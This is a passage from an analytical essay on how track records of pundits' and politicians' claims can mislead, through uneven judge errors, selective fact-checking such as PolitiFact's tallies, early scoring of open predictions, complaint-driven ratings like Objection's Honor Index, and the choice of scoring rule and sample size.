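Agreement among models still helps decide which verdicts a person should check. Kota's models were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Since their overall accuracy was 83%, they must have been right on only about 71% of the rest.

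### How a judge's errors reorder people

A judge's errors distort a ranking more when they affect some people more than others. Suppose a judge correctly marks 95% of everyone's true claims as right. Person A is right 60% of the time and makes specific claims, so the judge marks only 5% of A's false claims as right. Person B is right 50% of the time but makes vague claims, and the judge marks 40% of B's false ones as right because it can usually find some event that resembles what B described. The judge would therefore score A at 59% and B at 67.5%, ranking B higher even though A is right more often.

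| Out of 100 claims | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 50 |
| True and marked right | 57 | 47.5 |
| False but marked right | 2 | 20 |
| Published score | 59% | 67.5% |

B finishes 8.5 points ahead despite being right less often. The judge is still slightly more accurate than Kota's best method, giving the correct verdict on 86% of the 200 claims. B overtakes A once the judge marks more than 23% of B's false claims as true.

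A publisher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the scores. If *f* is the share of a person's false claims that the judge marks as true, the person's actual accuracy is (score − *f*) / (0.95 − *f*). This gives (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 60% for A and (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 50% for B.

The correction fails if the publisher uses one average error rate for both people. The judge passed 22 of the 90 false claims, or 24%. Using that rate, A's corrected accuracy is 49% and B's is 61%, so B still leads. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ranking is right from a single accuracy figure for the judge, even if it is reported honestly. The publisher has to measure the errors separately for each person, or at least separately for specific and loose claims.

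### Hindsight, disputed facts and circular evidence

Knowing the outcome can distort how someone writes the test for a claim, just as it can distort how they read a vague word. If the ceremony for the Michigan factory is in July and digging starts in October, someone writing the test in November could count either event as breaking ground.

Hindsight affects factual claims too. Statistical agencies revise their growth figures for years, so a commentator who quotes the first estimate correctly may look wrong later. Lenz instructed each model to evaluate the claim as of the date a user submitted it. The rule is sensible, but models may not be able to follow it, given how badly GPT-4o handled dates in the PledgeTracker comparison.

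Sometimes nobody can say whether a claim came true. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he had no tie. Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. They voted "No", which infuriated many traders.

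Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models with web search decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final ruling 90% of the time. This is impressive for disputed cases, but it measures agreement with the ruling, which in the case of the suit was a vote about the meaning of a word. The models may also have had help from articles published after the ruling. Wen and colleagues instructed them to use only earlier information, but the search engine could still return later articles.

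Such disputes are also hard to predict. Wen and colleagues showed models the rules of a question and asked whether people would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A publisher who tries to screen out contested claims by their wording will miss many of them, so the system also needs a "disputed" verdict.

On political subjects, the choice of sources can decide a dispute. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, nearly 99% of the sources that the models cited had a good credibility rating, but as a group they leaned left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the search engines or the supply of reliable articles caused this. A conservative politician who gets a low score can object that the sources lean left, and the publisher will need to do more than show that they were credible.

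A judge can also mistake the speaker's own words for independent evidence. Labour promised to give a new state company, Great British Energy, £8.3 billion. In June 2025 PledgeTracker reported that Great British Energy and a separate nuclear body would together invest more than £8.3 billion. Its wording reads like the government's own announcement. Full Fact's staff noticed that two bodies were now sharing the money and asked the government to explain. A less careful judge could have matched the figures and marked the promise as kept. News coverage makes this mistake easier, because ten articles quoting the same minister look like ten independent sources.

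Published verdicts can also become circular evidence. Lenz tried to stop the models from using its website but could not block the site for Gemini. In 10 of the 5,000 runs, a model cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim it was supposed to be judging. As a track record becomes better known, other judges will more often find it and repeat its mistakes.

### Tests, audits and appeals

It is safest to write the test for a claim, like the possible readings of a vague one, before the outcome is known. FutureSearch wrote its questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them the following January. It is too late to do this for old podcasts, but a publisher can have one model write the test from the transcript alone and another apply it. A grader can also commit to rules partway through the period a prediction covers. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted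 human-level AI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Human audits can measure the errors that remain. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for 100 questions. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate an overall error rate but not to compare people. To estimate how often the judge marks B's false claims as true, an auditor might check 40 of B's claims, of which about 20 would be false. This would take almost nine hours, and the estimate would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The auditor should also reach a verdict before seeing the model's, because a fluent explanation with links is easy to accept.

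Appeals take less work to run because other people look for the mistakes. On UMA, anyone who proposes an answer puts down a deposit, and others usually have between two hours and two days to challenge it. According to Kota, they challenge only about 1.5% of answers. The system relies on each question having traders on both sides, so that someone loses money if the answer is wrong.

A track record has no such balance, because the speaker has the strongest reason to appeal and will contest only unfavourable verdicts. If A and B successfully appeal every true claim that the judge marked false, A's score rises from 59% to 62% and B's from 67.5% to 70%. B still gets credit for the 20 false claims that the judge marked true, because B has no reason to report them.

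Outsiders therefore need to be able to challenge verdicts too, and to do so they must see the quotation, the test and the evidence. Even then, they may be unwilling to check. When Goldblatt invited readers to report wrong verdicts in the Marcus dataset, one replied that Goldblatt should already have done that work.

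## Which people and which claims get scored

A track record can mislead even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the score depends on which claims the judge sees. A person or a program has to choose whom to score and which of their statements to check. The scoring date also affects the result, because only some predictions will have resolved by then.

A sampling frame is the full list of people and statements from which a publisher draws the ones it scores. Most published scores come without one, so readers can't see what the publisher left out.

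### How 90% becomes 47%

Suppose a speaker makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. Fact-checkers look for claims that sound wrong, so they pick 10% of the false ones and only 1% of the true ones. This gives them 10 false claims and 9 true ones. They judge all 19 correctly, and the scorecard shows 9 true out of 19, or 47%.

Checking more claims doesn't correct the score if the team picks them the same way. A team twice the size that picked 20% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones would find 18 true out of 38 and again publish a score of 47%. A bigger sample reduces random error, but this error comes from the rule for picking claims.

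If checkers chose claims by the same rule for everyone, the scores would still rank people correctly. A second speaker, who is right 80% of the time, would get 8 true out of 28, or 29%. But some people's mistakes attract more attention than others'. If checkers picked only 4% of the second speaker's false claims, they would find 8 true and 8 false. That speaker would score 50% and rank above the first, who is right more often.

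### PolitiFact's scorecards

PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, publishes a running tally of its ratings for each person it covers. According to its profile on Find Your News, a directory of nonprofit newsrooms, its journalists read speeches, transcripts and press releases each day and select the most newsworthy and significant statements. Jacobson (2020), a PolitiFact reporter, adds that the claims should be "questionable". PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, said more bluntly in a 2009 television interview that if the staff think a politician or talk show host is wrong, "then we will fact-check it" (quoted in Smart Politics, 2011, a University of Minnesota blog).

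This is a sensible way to run a news service, because readers gain little from an article confirming something nobody doubted. But it makes the tallies a poor measure of a person's accuracy, because they mostly cover claims that looked false. In the same interview, Adair nonetheless compared the tallies to the back of a baseball card and called them a politician's "batting average".

When PolitiFact introduced scorecards for television networks, Sharockman, one of its staff, declined to say which network made the most false statements. He explained in *Q&A about our new network scorecards* that the staff don't check every statement and that the networks carry different amounts of political programming. In an article that put the share of poor ratings at 58% for Fox and 22% for CNN, PolitiFact told readers to be cautious about drawing broad conclusions.

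A percentage next to a name invites comparison, and PolitiFact's own headlines encourage it. Sharockman (2014), in *Fox down, MSNBC up on our network Truth-O-Meter scorecards*, reported the changes as if the networks were competing. Ramirez Uribe (2022), in *Donald Trump, the least accurate politician we've ever covered*, ranked Trump using claims that PolitiFact had chosen to check. Outside PolitiFact, the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *True or false* went further and turned the ratings into a single number per politician, giving Barack Obama 0.57 and Trump 0.23. Kevin Williamson of National Review, quoted by the John Locke Foundation, dismissed the network scorecards as "meaningless arithmetic on meaningless data."

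The individual checks can all be sound, and a list of several hundred false statements is informative whatever else the person said. Only the percentage of false statements is unreliable, and Trump's record shows why. By September 2020, according to Jacobson, PolitiFact had rated 618 of his 853 checked statements (72%) Mostly False or worse. By early 2024 it had checked 1,000, and it put the share at about 76%. These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the 147 statements checked in between were rated Mostly False or worse.

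Ramirez Uribe notes that Trump's latest statements checked by PolitiFact were false claims about election fraud. The tally would look the same whether Trump became less accurate after losing the 2020 election or the journalists stopped checking his more ordinary remarks once those claims dominated the news.

### The dispute over ratings by party

In 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier, who writes Smart Politics, counted PolitiFact's ratings of 511 statements it had checked between January 2010 and January 2011. Current and former officeholders made most of the statements. PolitiFact checked similar numbers from each party, 191 Republican and 179 Democratic, but it rated 39% of the Republican statements False or "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones.

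Ostermeier suspected that the selection was skewed, but acknowledged that Republicans might simply have made more false claims. His numbers fit both explanations. If PolitiFact was ten times as likely to pick a false claim as any other claim from either party, its ratings would imply that about 6% of Republican claims and 1.4% of Democratic claims were false. But if 5% of each party's claims were false, PolitiFact would get the same ratings if it was 12 times as likely to pick a false claim as any other claim from Republicans, and 2.7 times as likely from Democrats.

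One reader commented under the article that a critic would need to show either that PolitiFact had ignored widely heard Democratic falsehoods or that it judged the parties by different standards. The reader also suggested that a party out of power may speak more loosely because fewer people scrutinise it. That would explain why most of the falsehoods came from the party that did not control the government, which Ostermeier had found odd.

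The gap was also much smaller among people and groups outside elected office. Smart Politics reports that conservatives got one of the three worst ratings for 50% of their statements and liberals for 41%. Counting only the two worst ratings, as in the comparison of officeholders, liberals did slightly worse, at 31% to conservatives' 29%. These percentages are based on just over 80 statements, too few for either gap to mean much, but they are hard to reconcile with a general hostility to conservatives.

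PolitiFact responds to the charge of bias by saying that it doesn't try to balance its ratings. In *PolitiFact is not biased*, Holan (2018) writes that the staff judge each statement separately, and that a person or party who makes a series of inaccurate statements will tend to get checked more. A quota would be a bad remedy, because it would hide any real difference between the parties. But Holan defends the ratings of individual statements, and the critics' better argument is about the totals. According to Adair, as quoted by the conservative Capital Research Center, Holan has often said that the Truth-O-Meter is "not a scientific instrument".

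Critics often count the wrong thing too. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complains that PolitiFact rated 68 Republican statements and only 23 Democratic ones in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact says it checks the party in power more often, and Republicans then held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Checking one side more doesn't lower its percentage if the checkers pick true and false claims in the same proportions as before. The speaker in the earlier example still scored 47% when the number of checks doubled. If the checkers had picked twice as many false claims but the same number of true ones, the score would have fallen to 9 out of 29, or 31%.

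In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that the way fact-checkers choose statements, weigh evidence and reach verdicts falls short of the standards of social science. Fact-checkers don't sample statements systematically, so their ratings can't show how honest a politician is overall. Uscinski and Butler also objected to giving one rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions before the event.

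Michelle Amazeen, who studies political communication, pointed out in her reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), that Uscinski and Butler had taken their own examples from a mixture of outlets, some of which did not check facts regularly, and had not counted how often the faults occurred. They had therefore selected their evidence in the way they criticised. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

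Amazeen's reply is a good defence of fact-checking, but it doesn't justify the scorecards. Two organisations that agreed on all 19 verdicts in the earlier example would both publish 47%, however the 19 claims were chosen. The choice of claims also seems to be largely discretionary. In Lim's comparison, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker mostly picked different claims, although the two teams have much the same purpose.

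### Predictions that haven't resolved yet

Software can avoid part of this problem by checking everything a person says on a given show. But it can't check a prediction until the outcome is known, and that often happens sooner for predictions that come true than for those that fail.

Suppose a speaker predicts that 100 different events will each happen within five years, and half of them do, at an even rate of ten a year. After two years, the judge can mark 20 predictions right but none wrong, because the other 80 events still have three years in which to happen. The speaker's published score at that point is 20 out of 20, even though only half of the predictions will come true.

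Someone who predicted that none of these events would happen within five years would have a score of zero on the same day.

| Time since the predictions | Events so far | Still open | Score for "it will happen" | Score for "it won't happen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 years | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 years | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 years | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

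Both speakers are equally accurate, but the table shows this only in the fifth year. "This will never happen" is even worse for the speaker, because an event can prove it wrong at any time and it has no deadline after which it would be proved right.

Early scoring therefore favours people who predict change over people who expect things to stay as they are. The experts Tetlock studied predicted too much change, so a system that counts only resolved predictions could reward that mistake for years.

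The bias fades slowly when someone keeps making predictions. If the first speaker makes 100 new five-year predictions at the start of every year, the score is 75% after five years and still 57% after ten, although only half of the predictions ever come true. Old failures accumulate, but each new batch produces only successes at first. This may also have contributed to Jason Calacanis's apparent improvement between 2020 and 2025.

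The size of the bias depends on how people phrase their forecasts. A forecast about a particular date, such as the result of an election, resolves as right or wrong on the same day, so it doesn't add to the bias. A forecast that something will happen "by 2030" does, because it can be scored as right as soon as the event happens but usually can't be scored as wrong until 2030. Two commentators with the same foresight can therefore get different scores because one talks about elections and the other about technology.

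### People known for one correct prediction

A publisher also has to decide whom to score. The obvious candidates are people with a reputation for foresight, such as an investor who predicted a crash. But Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

They argue that because forecasters work from imperfect information, those with good judgment stay fairly close to what usually happens and rarely predict anything extreme. Forecasters who trust every hunch predict extremes often, so when an extreme event does occur, most of the people who predicted it will be the ones who trust their hunches.

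Suppose the stock market crashes in one year out of 20, and 100 commentators each say every January whether it will crash. Seventy-five are cautious and always say no. Twenty guess, predicting a crash in about half of all years, and five are always right. In a year with a crash, 15 people will have predicted it, ten of them by guessing. Over many years, those 15 are right 67% of the time on average, and the 85 who missed the crash are right 90% of the time.

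Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters from 2002 to 2005. In the surveys, they treated a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

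The result depends on what counts as a good record. The 75 cautious commentators are right 95% of the time, but they can't help someone who wants to know when a crash is coming. An investor might accept several false alarms for one correct warning, but the 20 who guess are right in only one of every 20 warnings, which is exactly the base rate.

A correct extreme forecast doesn't prove that someone has poor judgment either. In the example, it raises the chance that a commentator has perfect foresight from 5% to 33%. A publisher can distinguish the five with perfect foresight from the ten without it by scoring everything they predicted except the forecast that made them famous, because everyone got onto the list by being right about that one.

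Choosing people for a famous mistake can make good forecasters look bad. In 1998 Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. People still quote this as evidence that he forecasts badly, and a list of bad forecasters compiled from memory would probably include him. Yet he had the best score in the Hamilton College study, which picked its candidates at random.

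### Objection and the Honor Index

The American start-up Objection let paying customers choose what to score. It opened on 15 April 2026, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. Its founder, the lawyer Aron D'Souza, led the legal strategy in the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against the gossip site Gawker. The suit bankrupted Gawker in 2016, and the investor Peter Thiel, who secretly funded it, also backs Objection.

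Anyone could pay Objection $2,000 or more to challenge a published statement, even if the article was not about them. Investigators, who the company said included former FBI and CIA staff, gathered evidence and invited the journalist to respond. A panel of language models from several companies gave the verdict. The verdict was binding if both sides had agreed to arbitration. Objection published it even if the journalist refused to take part.

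Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* reports that each verdict would also feed a public score attached to the journalist's name, the "Honor Index". Ward-Brennan, in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, describes a ratings card for every journalist in the world, based on their articles' use of anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language. A program could measure these features without waiting for complaints, but they describe how a journalist writes and finds sources, not whether the article is accurate.

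D'Souza argues that the company is needed because ordinary people can't afford to challenge what journalists publish about them. The Gawker litigation took ten years and millions of dollars by his account, and even a celebrity like Hogan couldn't pay for it alone. In Objection's launch statement, D'Souza promised a decision within 72 hours and a public archive of the evidence. He told Edwin Smith, of the magazine Spear's, that customers mainly wanted vindication rather than money. He also objects to anonymous sources because they give journalists a power that readers can't check, and he argues that AI judges are more consistent than human ones.

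Critics say Objection would intimidate journalists. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SAN it was a recipe for "sending mobs to harass journalists". Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that it would discourage whistleblowers. Objection's rules ranked anonymous sources as the lowest form of evidence, although such sources were essential to the reporting on Watergate. Dawes (2026), in *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system*, argues that the company lets people harass reporters for much less than a lawsuit would cost.

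The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reports that D'Souza defended the use of AI judges by relying on a paper by two legal scholars, in which a language model followed precedent more consistently than human judges did. The scholars rejected the conclusion that the model was the better judge, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would be unjust.

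An index built from complaints would be misleading even if the tribunal judged every case correctly, because a reporter's score would mostly reflect how many rich people the reporter had displeased. Suppose an investigative reporter publishes 2,000 factual claims in a year and gets 20 of them wrong. People who dislike the coverage challenge four of the wrong claims and six of the right ones. The tribunal rules correctly on all ten, and the reporter scores 60%, although 99% of the year's claims were true. A gardening columnist who makes just as many mistakes gets no complaints and keeps a clean record.

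About two weeks after the launch, Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* found that Objection's employees had started every public case, so the early cases were not even a sample of customers' complaints. They concerned, among others, a New York Times report on David Sacks, a Wall Street Journal report on Trump and Jeffrey Epstein, and a claim by the podcaster Candace Owens that the French president's wife is a man. The company had not yet published a grade for any real journalist, but its sample card took points off reporters who didn't take part in investigations, which would lower the score of someone whose reporting was entirely accurate.

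Another case was against Hannah Broughton, a reporter at the British newspaper the Mirror, over a report that Amazon employees had to keep working near a dead colleague. Broughton had summarised and credited an investigation by another outlet, The Western Edge, but the evidence listed in the case didn't include the original article. When The Intercept asked why the case named Broughton, D'Souza answered that repeating a claim is no defence in defamation law, which is generally correct. But scoring a credited summary like original reporting makes it hard to tell who made the mistake.

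In late May 2026, Objection replaced its website with a notice that it was rebuilding "due to feedback". D'Souza told the Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay more for them. In July, WBUR interviewed Gary Baum for *Objection* (2026). Baum, a Hollywood Reporter journalist, had received an email saying that someone had filed an objection to one of his articles. The service doesn't appear to have relaunched.

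Salon predicted that Objection would fail because journalists would refuse to cooperate. The company couldn't force them to, but it could publish verdicts and scores without them. D'Souza has a point about access, since many people whom the press misrepresents can't afford to sue. A cheap complaints procedure could be a good way to correct a particular article, but it can't measure a journalist's accuracy, because nobody pays to challenge articles they are happy with.

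### Sampling, denominators and deadlines

A publisher who wants to measure accuracy can draw claims at random from a stated set, such as everything a senator said in floor speeches and television interviews during one year. For the speaker with 900 true claims out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 would give a score of about 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. At the prices Forethought assumed, a language model could check those 100 claims for $2 to $20.

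Critics usually object that a random sample contains too many trivial claims, such as a senator's remark that Ohio is a state. To exclude these, the publisher can set a test of importance, such as coverage by at least three news outlets, and then sample at random from the claims that pass. The test must not depend on whether a claim sounds false. News coverage partly depends on this, because outlets report outrageous falsehoods more often, so the score would describe a person's widely reported claims rather than all of them.

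Fact-checkers who prefer to concentrate on suspicious claims can still produce a fair score if they pick claims at random within each group and record the share they picked from each. In the first example, they would first have to sort the claims into suspicious and ordinary ones. Suppose for simplicity that they sort them perfectly, so that the suspicious group contains all the false claims and no true ones. They check one in ten suspicious claims, each of which counts for 10, and one in 100 ordinary claims, each of which counts for 100. The 10 false claims they check then count for 100 and the 9 true ones for 900, which gives the correct score of 90%. If chance had produced 6 true claims instead of 9, the estimate would have been 86%, and with 12 it would have been 92%.

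This correction needs known rates, which PolitiFact's tallies don't have. Working them out afterwards would require checking a random sample of the claims PolitiFact passed over.

Automated systems also cover only some people and claims, even if their makers don't state which. The website that grades *All-In* covers the predictions its software finds in the show, but not what the hosts write elsewhere. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* leaves out any subject without a Kalshi contract. Dave Goldblatt's dataset covers Gary Marcus's Substack posts, where Marcus has time to choose his words, but not his interviews. A publisher should save the material when it appears, before the people scored can delete it.

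The list of people needs a rule as well, ideally one that the publisher fixes before looking at anyone's results. Luu did this by using Wikipedia's list of futurists. The Hamilton students also had a rule, but they replaced anyone with fewer than five testable predictions, which removed some of the vaguest pundits. Keeping such people on the published list and marking them "too few predictions to score" would be more informative.

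Scores also need denominators that include claims that are still open or too vague to judge. "80% right" could mean that 40 of the 50 claims a judge could resolve were right, in a sample of 200 where 90 were still open and 60 were too vague. Even these counts can't show how many of the 150 unresolved claims would have turned out right.

The remedy for predictions with a deadline is to score them only when the deadline arrives. A five-year prediction made in 2024 would enter the score in 2029, even if it came true in 2025. Counting successes early would bring the bias back, but the page could list them as "happened, not yet scored" in the meantime. The same rule would protect a person who predicted that something would not happen.

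Waiting for deadlines to pass makes the scores much less useful in the meantime. After one year, a record would contain only predictions with deadlines of a year or less, which may reveal little about a person's long-range judgment. A publisher could offer an interim figure, such as "20 of 100 five-year predictions have come true after two years". This doesn't account for what happens later, but it avoids presenting 20 early successes as a perfect record. No amount of waiting can confirm a prediction that something will never happen, so the publisher has to choose a date in advance or leave the prediction unscored.

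## Turning verdicts into a score and a ranking

Once a judge has given verdicts on a fair selection of claims, the publisher has to combine those verdicts into a score. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same people in opposite orders, even if nobody disputes any of the verdicts.

### The measures in use

In the table, *o* is 1 if a claim came true and 0 if it didn't, *p* is the probability the speaker gave it, and *b* is a benchmark probability, such as a market price on the day of the claim.

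| Measure | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | right ÷ (right + wrong) | A verdict on each claim |
| Points | total points ÷ claims, with perhaps half a point for a near miss | Verdicts with a middle category |
| Letter grades | average of the grades, with A as 4, B as 3 and so on | A judge's overall impression |
| Brier score | average of (*p* − *o*)² | The speaker's probabilities |
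| Surplus of correct claims | sum of (*o* − *b*) | Benchmark probabilities |
| Brier score against a benchmark | average of (*b* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)² | Both sets of probabilities |

The first three need the least information, which is why most published track records use them. Letter grades also let a judge reward good reasoning behind a wrong prediction, but readers then can't tell how much of a B is for accuracy.

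Brier scores are hard to read because they are in squared units and lower is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a "Brier Index", which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). They use it for ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. A group of "superforecasters", people with excellent results in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 there, or an index of 70.6%. The index measures how close the forecast probabilities were to the outcomes, not how often the forecaster was right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51%.

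The index is not a proper scoring rule in general, although Kučinskas and colleagues state that it still is. For a single forecast, it equals 100% minus the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggeration. This makes it a bad way to score one remark, but the problem nearly disappears for the average of a long record, which the index displays well.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on an event that then occurs. That may suit gamblers, who can lose everything on one bet, but it is a poor choice for podcasts, where a single casual "no way" could ruin a speaker's record if a judge reads it as 0%.

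### Allowing for difficulty

Suppose commentator A makes 50 claims that informed observers rate 95% likely at the time, and 47 come true. Commentator B makes 50 claims that the same observers rate 30% likely, and 20 come true. A is right 94% of the time and B only 40%. But the observers' ratings imply that 47.5 of A's claims and 15 of B's would come true, so A got half a claim fewer right than expected and B got five more.

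B may still have been lucky. If each of B's claims really had a 30% chance of coming true and the claims were independent, 20 or more would come true about 8% of the time. B's surplus is also likely to vary much more than A's. A perfect record would have put A only 2.5 claims ahead, while B could have finished between 15 behind and 35 ahead. Ranking by surplus therefore tends to put people who make bold claims at both the top and the bottom.

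A surplus also doesn't mean that listeners should believe B, since 30 of the 50 claims were false. B's record suggests that when B makes such a claim, a listener should raise the observers' 30% to about 40%. B noticed something the observers missed but was far too confident about it. If B had called each claim 70% likely, B's Brier score would have been 0.33, worse than the observers' 0.25.

### Where the benchmark comes from

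Base rates are the easiest benchmark to produce because anyone with historical data can compute them, but the publisher has to decide which cases to count. For a claim that a government will fall within a year, the publisher could count all governments or only coalitions with a tiny majority, which probably fall much more often. A speaker who correctly predicted the fall of Europe's most fragile coalition would look exceptional against the first benchmark but only average against the second.

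Market prices and crowd forecasts take account of the particular case, but they exist only for questions that somebody has asked. *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions* describes how Metaculus has tried to connect such forecasts to what public figures say. Each figure has a page of quoted predictions with links to the news source, and users can attach forecasting questions to each prediction or report new predictions. Metaculus creates a page for a new figure after accepting three submissions, each with a direct quotation, a source, a date and at least one related question. One such page, *Matthew Yglesias*, collects predictions by the American blogger and journalist.

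Metaculus calls the feature experimental and invites readers to judge the public figures for themselves. It provides material for a benchmark but no score. Ideally, a linked question has exactly the same terms as the prediction, and other linked questions only add context. In one of Metaculus' examples, Joe Biden had said that he planned to run for re-election, and users could link that remark to a question about whether he would run or to one about whether he would be the Democratic nominee in 2024. Biden ran but withdrew in July 2024, so the two questions had different answers.

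The example also shows a problem with comparing politicians to a crowd. Biden had inside information about whether he would run, and some control over the result, because it was his decision. Beating the forecasters on that question would therefore not show that he was good at foreseeing events. Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX's Starship would carry passengers around the moon in 2023, another of Metaculus' examples, was also partly a promise.

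A benchmark has to date from just before the claim. If Biden's announcement moves the crowd's forecast from 70% to 90%, using the later figure denies him credit for the information he supplied. For claims that no crowd or market forecast, a publisher could get a probability from a language model, but only one with no information about the outcome.

### Comparing people who talk about different things

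Forecasting researchers often handle difficulty by subtracting the score that others got on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. ForecastBench's version, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives it, is

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty.

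If a forecaster scores 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25, and the average difficulty is 0.12, the adjusted score is 0.07. The adjustment doesn't depend on what the forecaster said, so forecasters still do best by stating what they actually believe.

A publisher may also want to show results for easy and hard questions separately. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by how uncertain the combined forecast was, regardless of the outcome. Sorting by how badly everyone did would class any question with a surprising result as "hard", even if it had seemed easy beforehand.

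These methods work best when many people answer the same questions, and public figures rarely do. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of one financial analyst who covers car makers and another who covers telecommunications. The two analysts forecast different events, so a difference in their Brier scores might only mean that one industry is easier to predict. People also tend to choose questions they find easy or know well, so their average scores overstate their general ability.

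Bo and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's skill at the same time. It gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. They tested it on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament whose participants chose which questions to answer. Skill estimates from the first three years predicted participants' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier average Brier scores did.

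The method assumes that a single underlying skill explains how well people do on every question. This may be roughly true of volunteers who all forecast world politics, but it is much less plausible for a list that includes an economist, a general and a venture capitalist.

MacKay is more pessimistic and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. Dividing by a baseline score doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.09 where it rains one day in ten and 0.25 where it rains one day in two. A forecaster who beats both baselines by 0.02 has therefore improved on the first by 22% and on the second by 8%.

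Even ForecastBench has this difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound. For public figures, the adjustment has to rely even more on the benchmark, because they have usually answered no questions in common.

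### How much a score could change by chance

A speaker who gets 24 of 40 independent claims right scores 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 15 points either way, from 45% to 75%. The record could therefore come from random guessing or from considerable skill. Halving the interval would take four times as many claims, or 160.

Comparing two people is harder because both scores are uncertain. If a second speaker gets 20 of 40 right, the gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Each speaker would need about 190 claims before a 10-point gap exceeded its margin of error.

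Probabilities contain more information than verdicts. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting correct answers an "extremely inefficient" way to compare forecasters. But Brier scores need long records too. MacKay imagines a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off on events whose true probability is 50%. Over 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. The chance falls to 2% over 400 questions.

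These calculations assume that the claims are independent, but a commentator's claims seldom are. Someone who expects a recession may also predict falling share prices, rising unemployment, interest-rate cuts and a government defeat, then repeat all of it the next week. If the 40 claims are really eight opinions, each expressed five times, and all the versions of an opinion turn out right or wrong together, the effective sample size is eight and the margin grows from 15 to 34 points.

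In most cases the versions will be linked less tightly. A standard approximation for the effective sample is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number of versions of each opinion, and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 claims are worth about 13 independent ones, and the margin is 26 points. A publisher who doesn't know the correlation can group the claims by opinion and calculate the margin from the differences between groups.

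Claims with different wordings and subjects can also depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider questions asked in 2023 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who assumed the same winner throughout would do extremely well or extremely badly depending on that one result, which looked equally likely to go either way at the time. In the Hamilton College study, Senator Lindsey Graham's repeated predictions of a McCain victory had the same effect on a smaller scale.

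### Why the top of a ranking is partly luck

The more people a publisher ranks, the luckier the winner is likely to be. If 100 commentators each make 40 independent claims and all of them are guessing, the best will typically score about 70%, which would look impressive to anyone who saw only that record.

MacKay tells a similar story about a contest at the University of York, where members of the mathematics department gave probabilities for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needed a margin of more than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. The leading 15 to 20 people could have finished three to five places higher or lower by chance.

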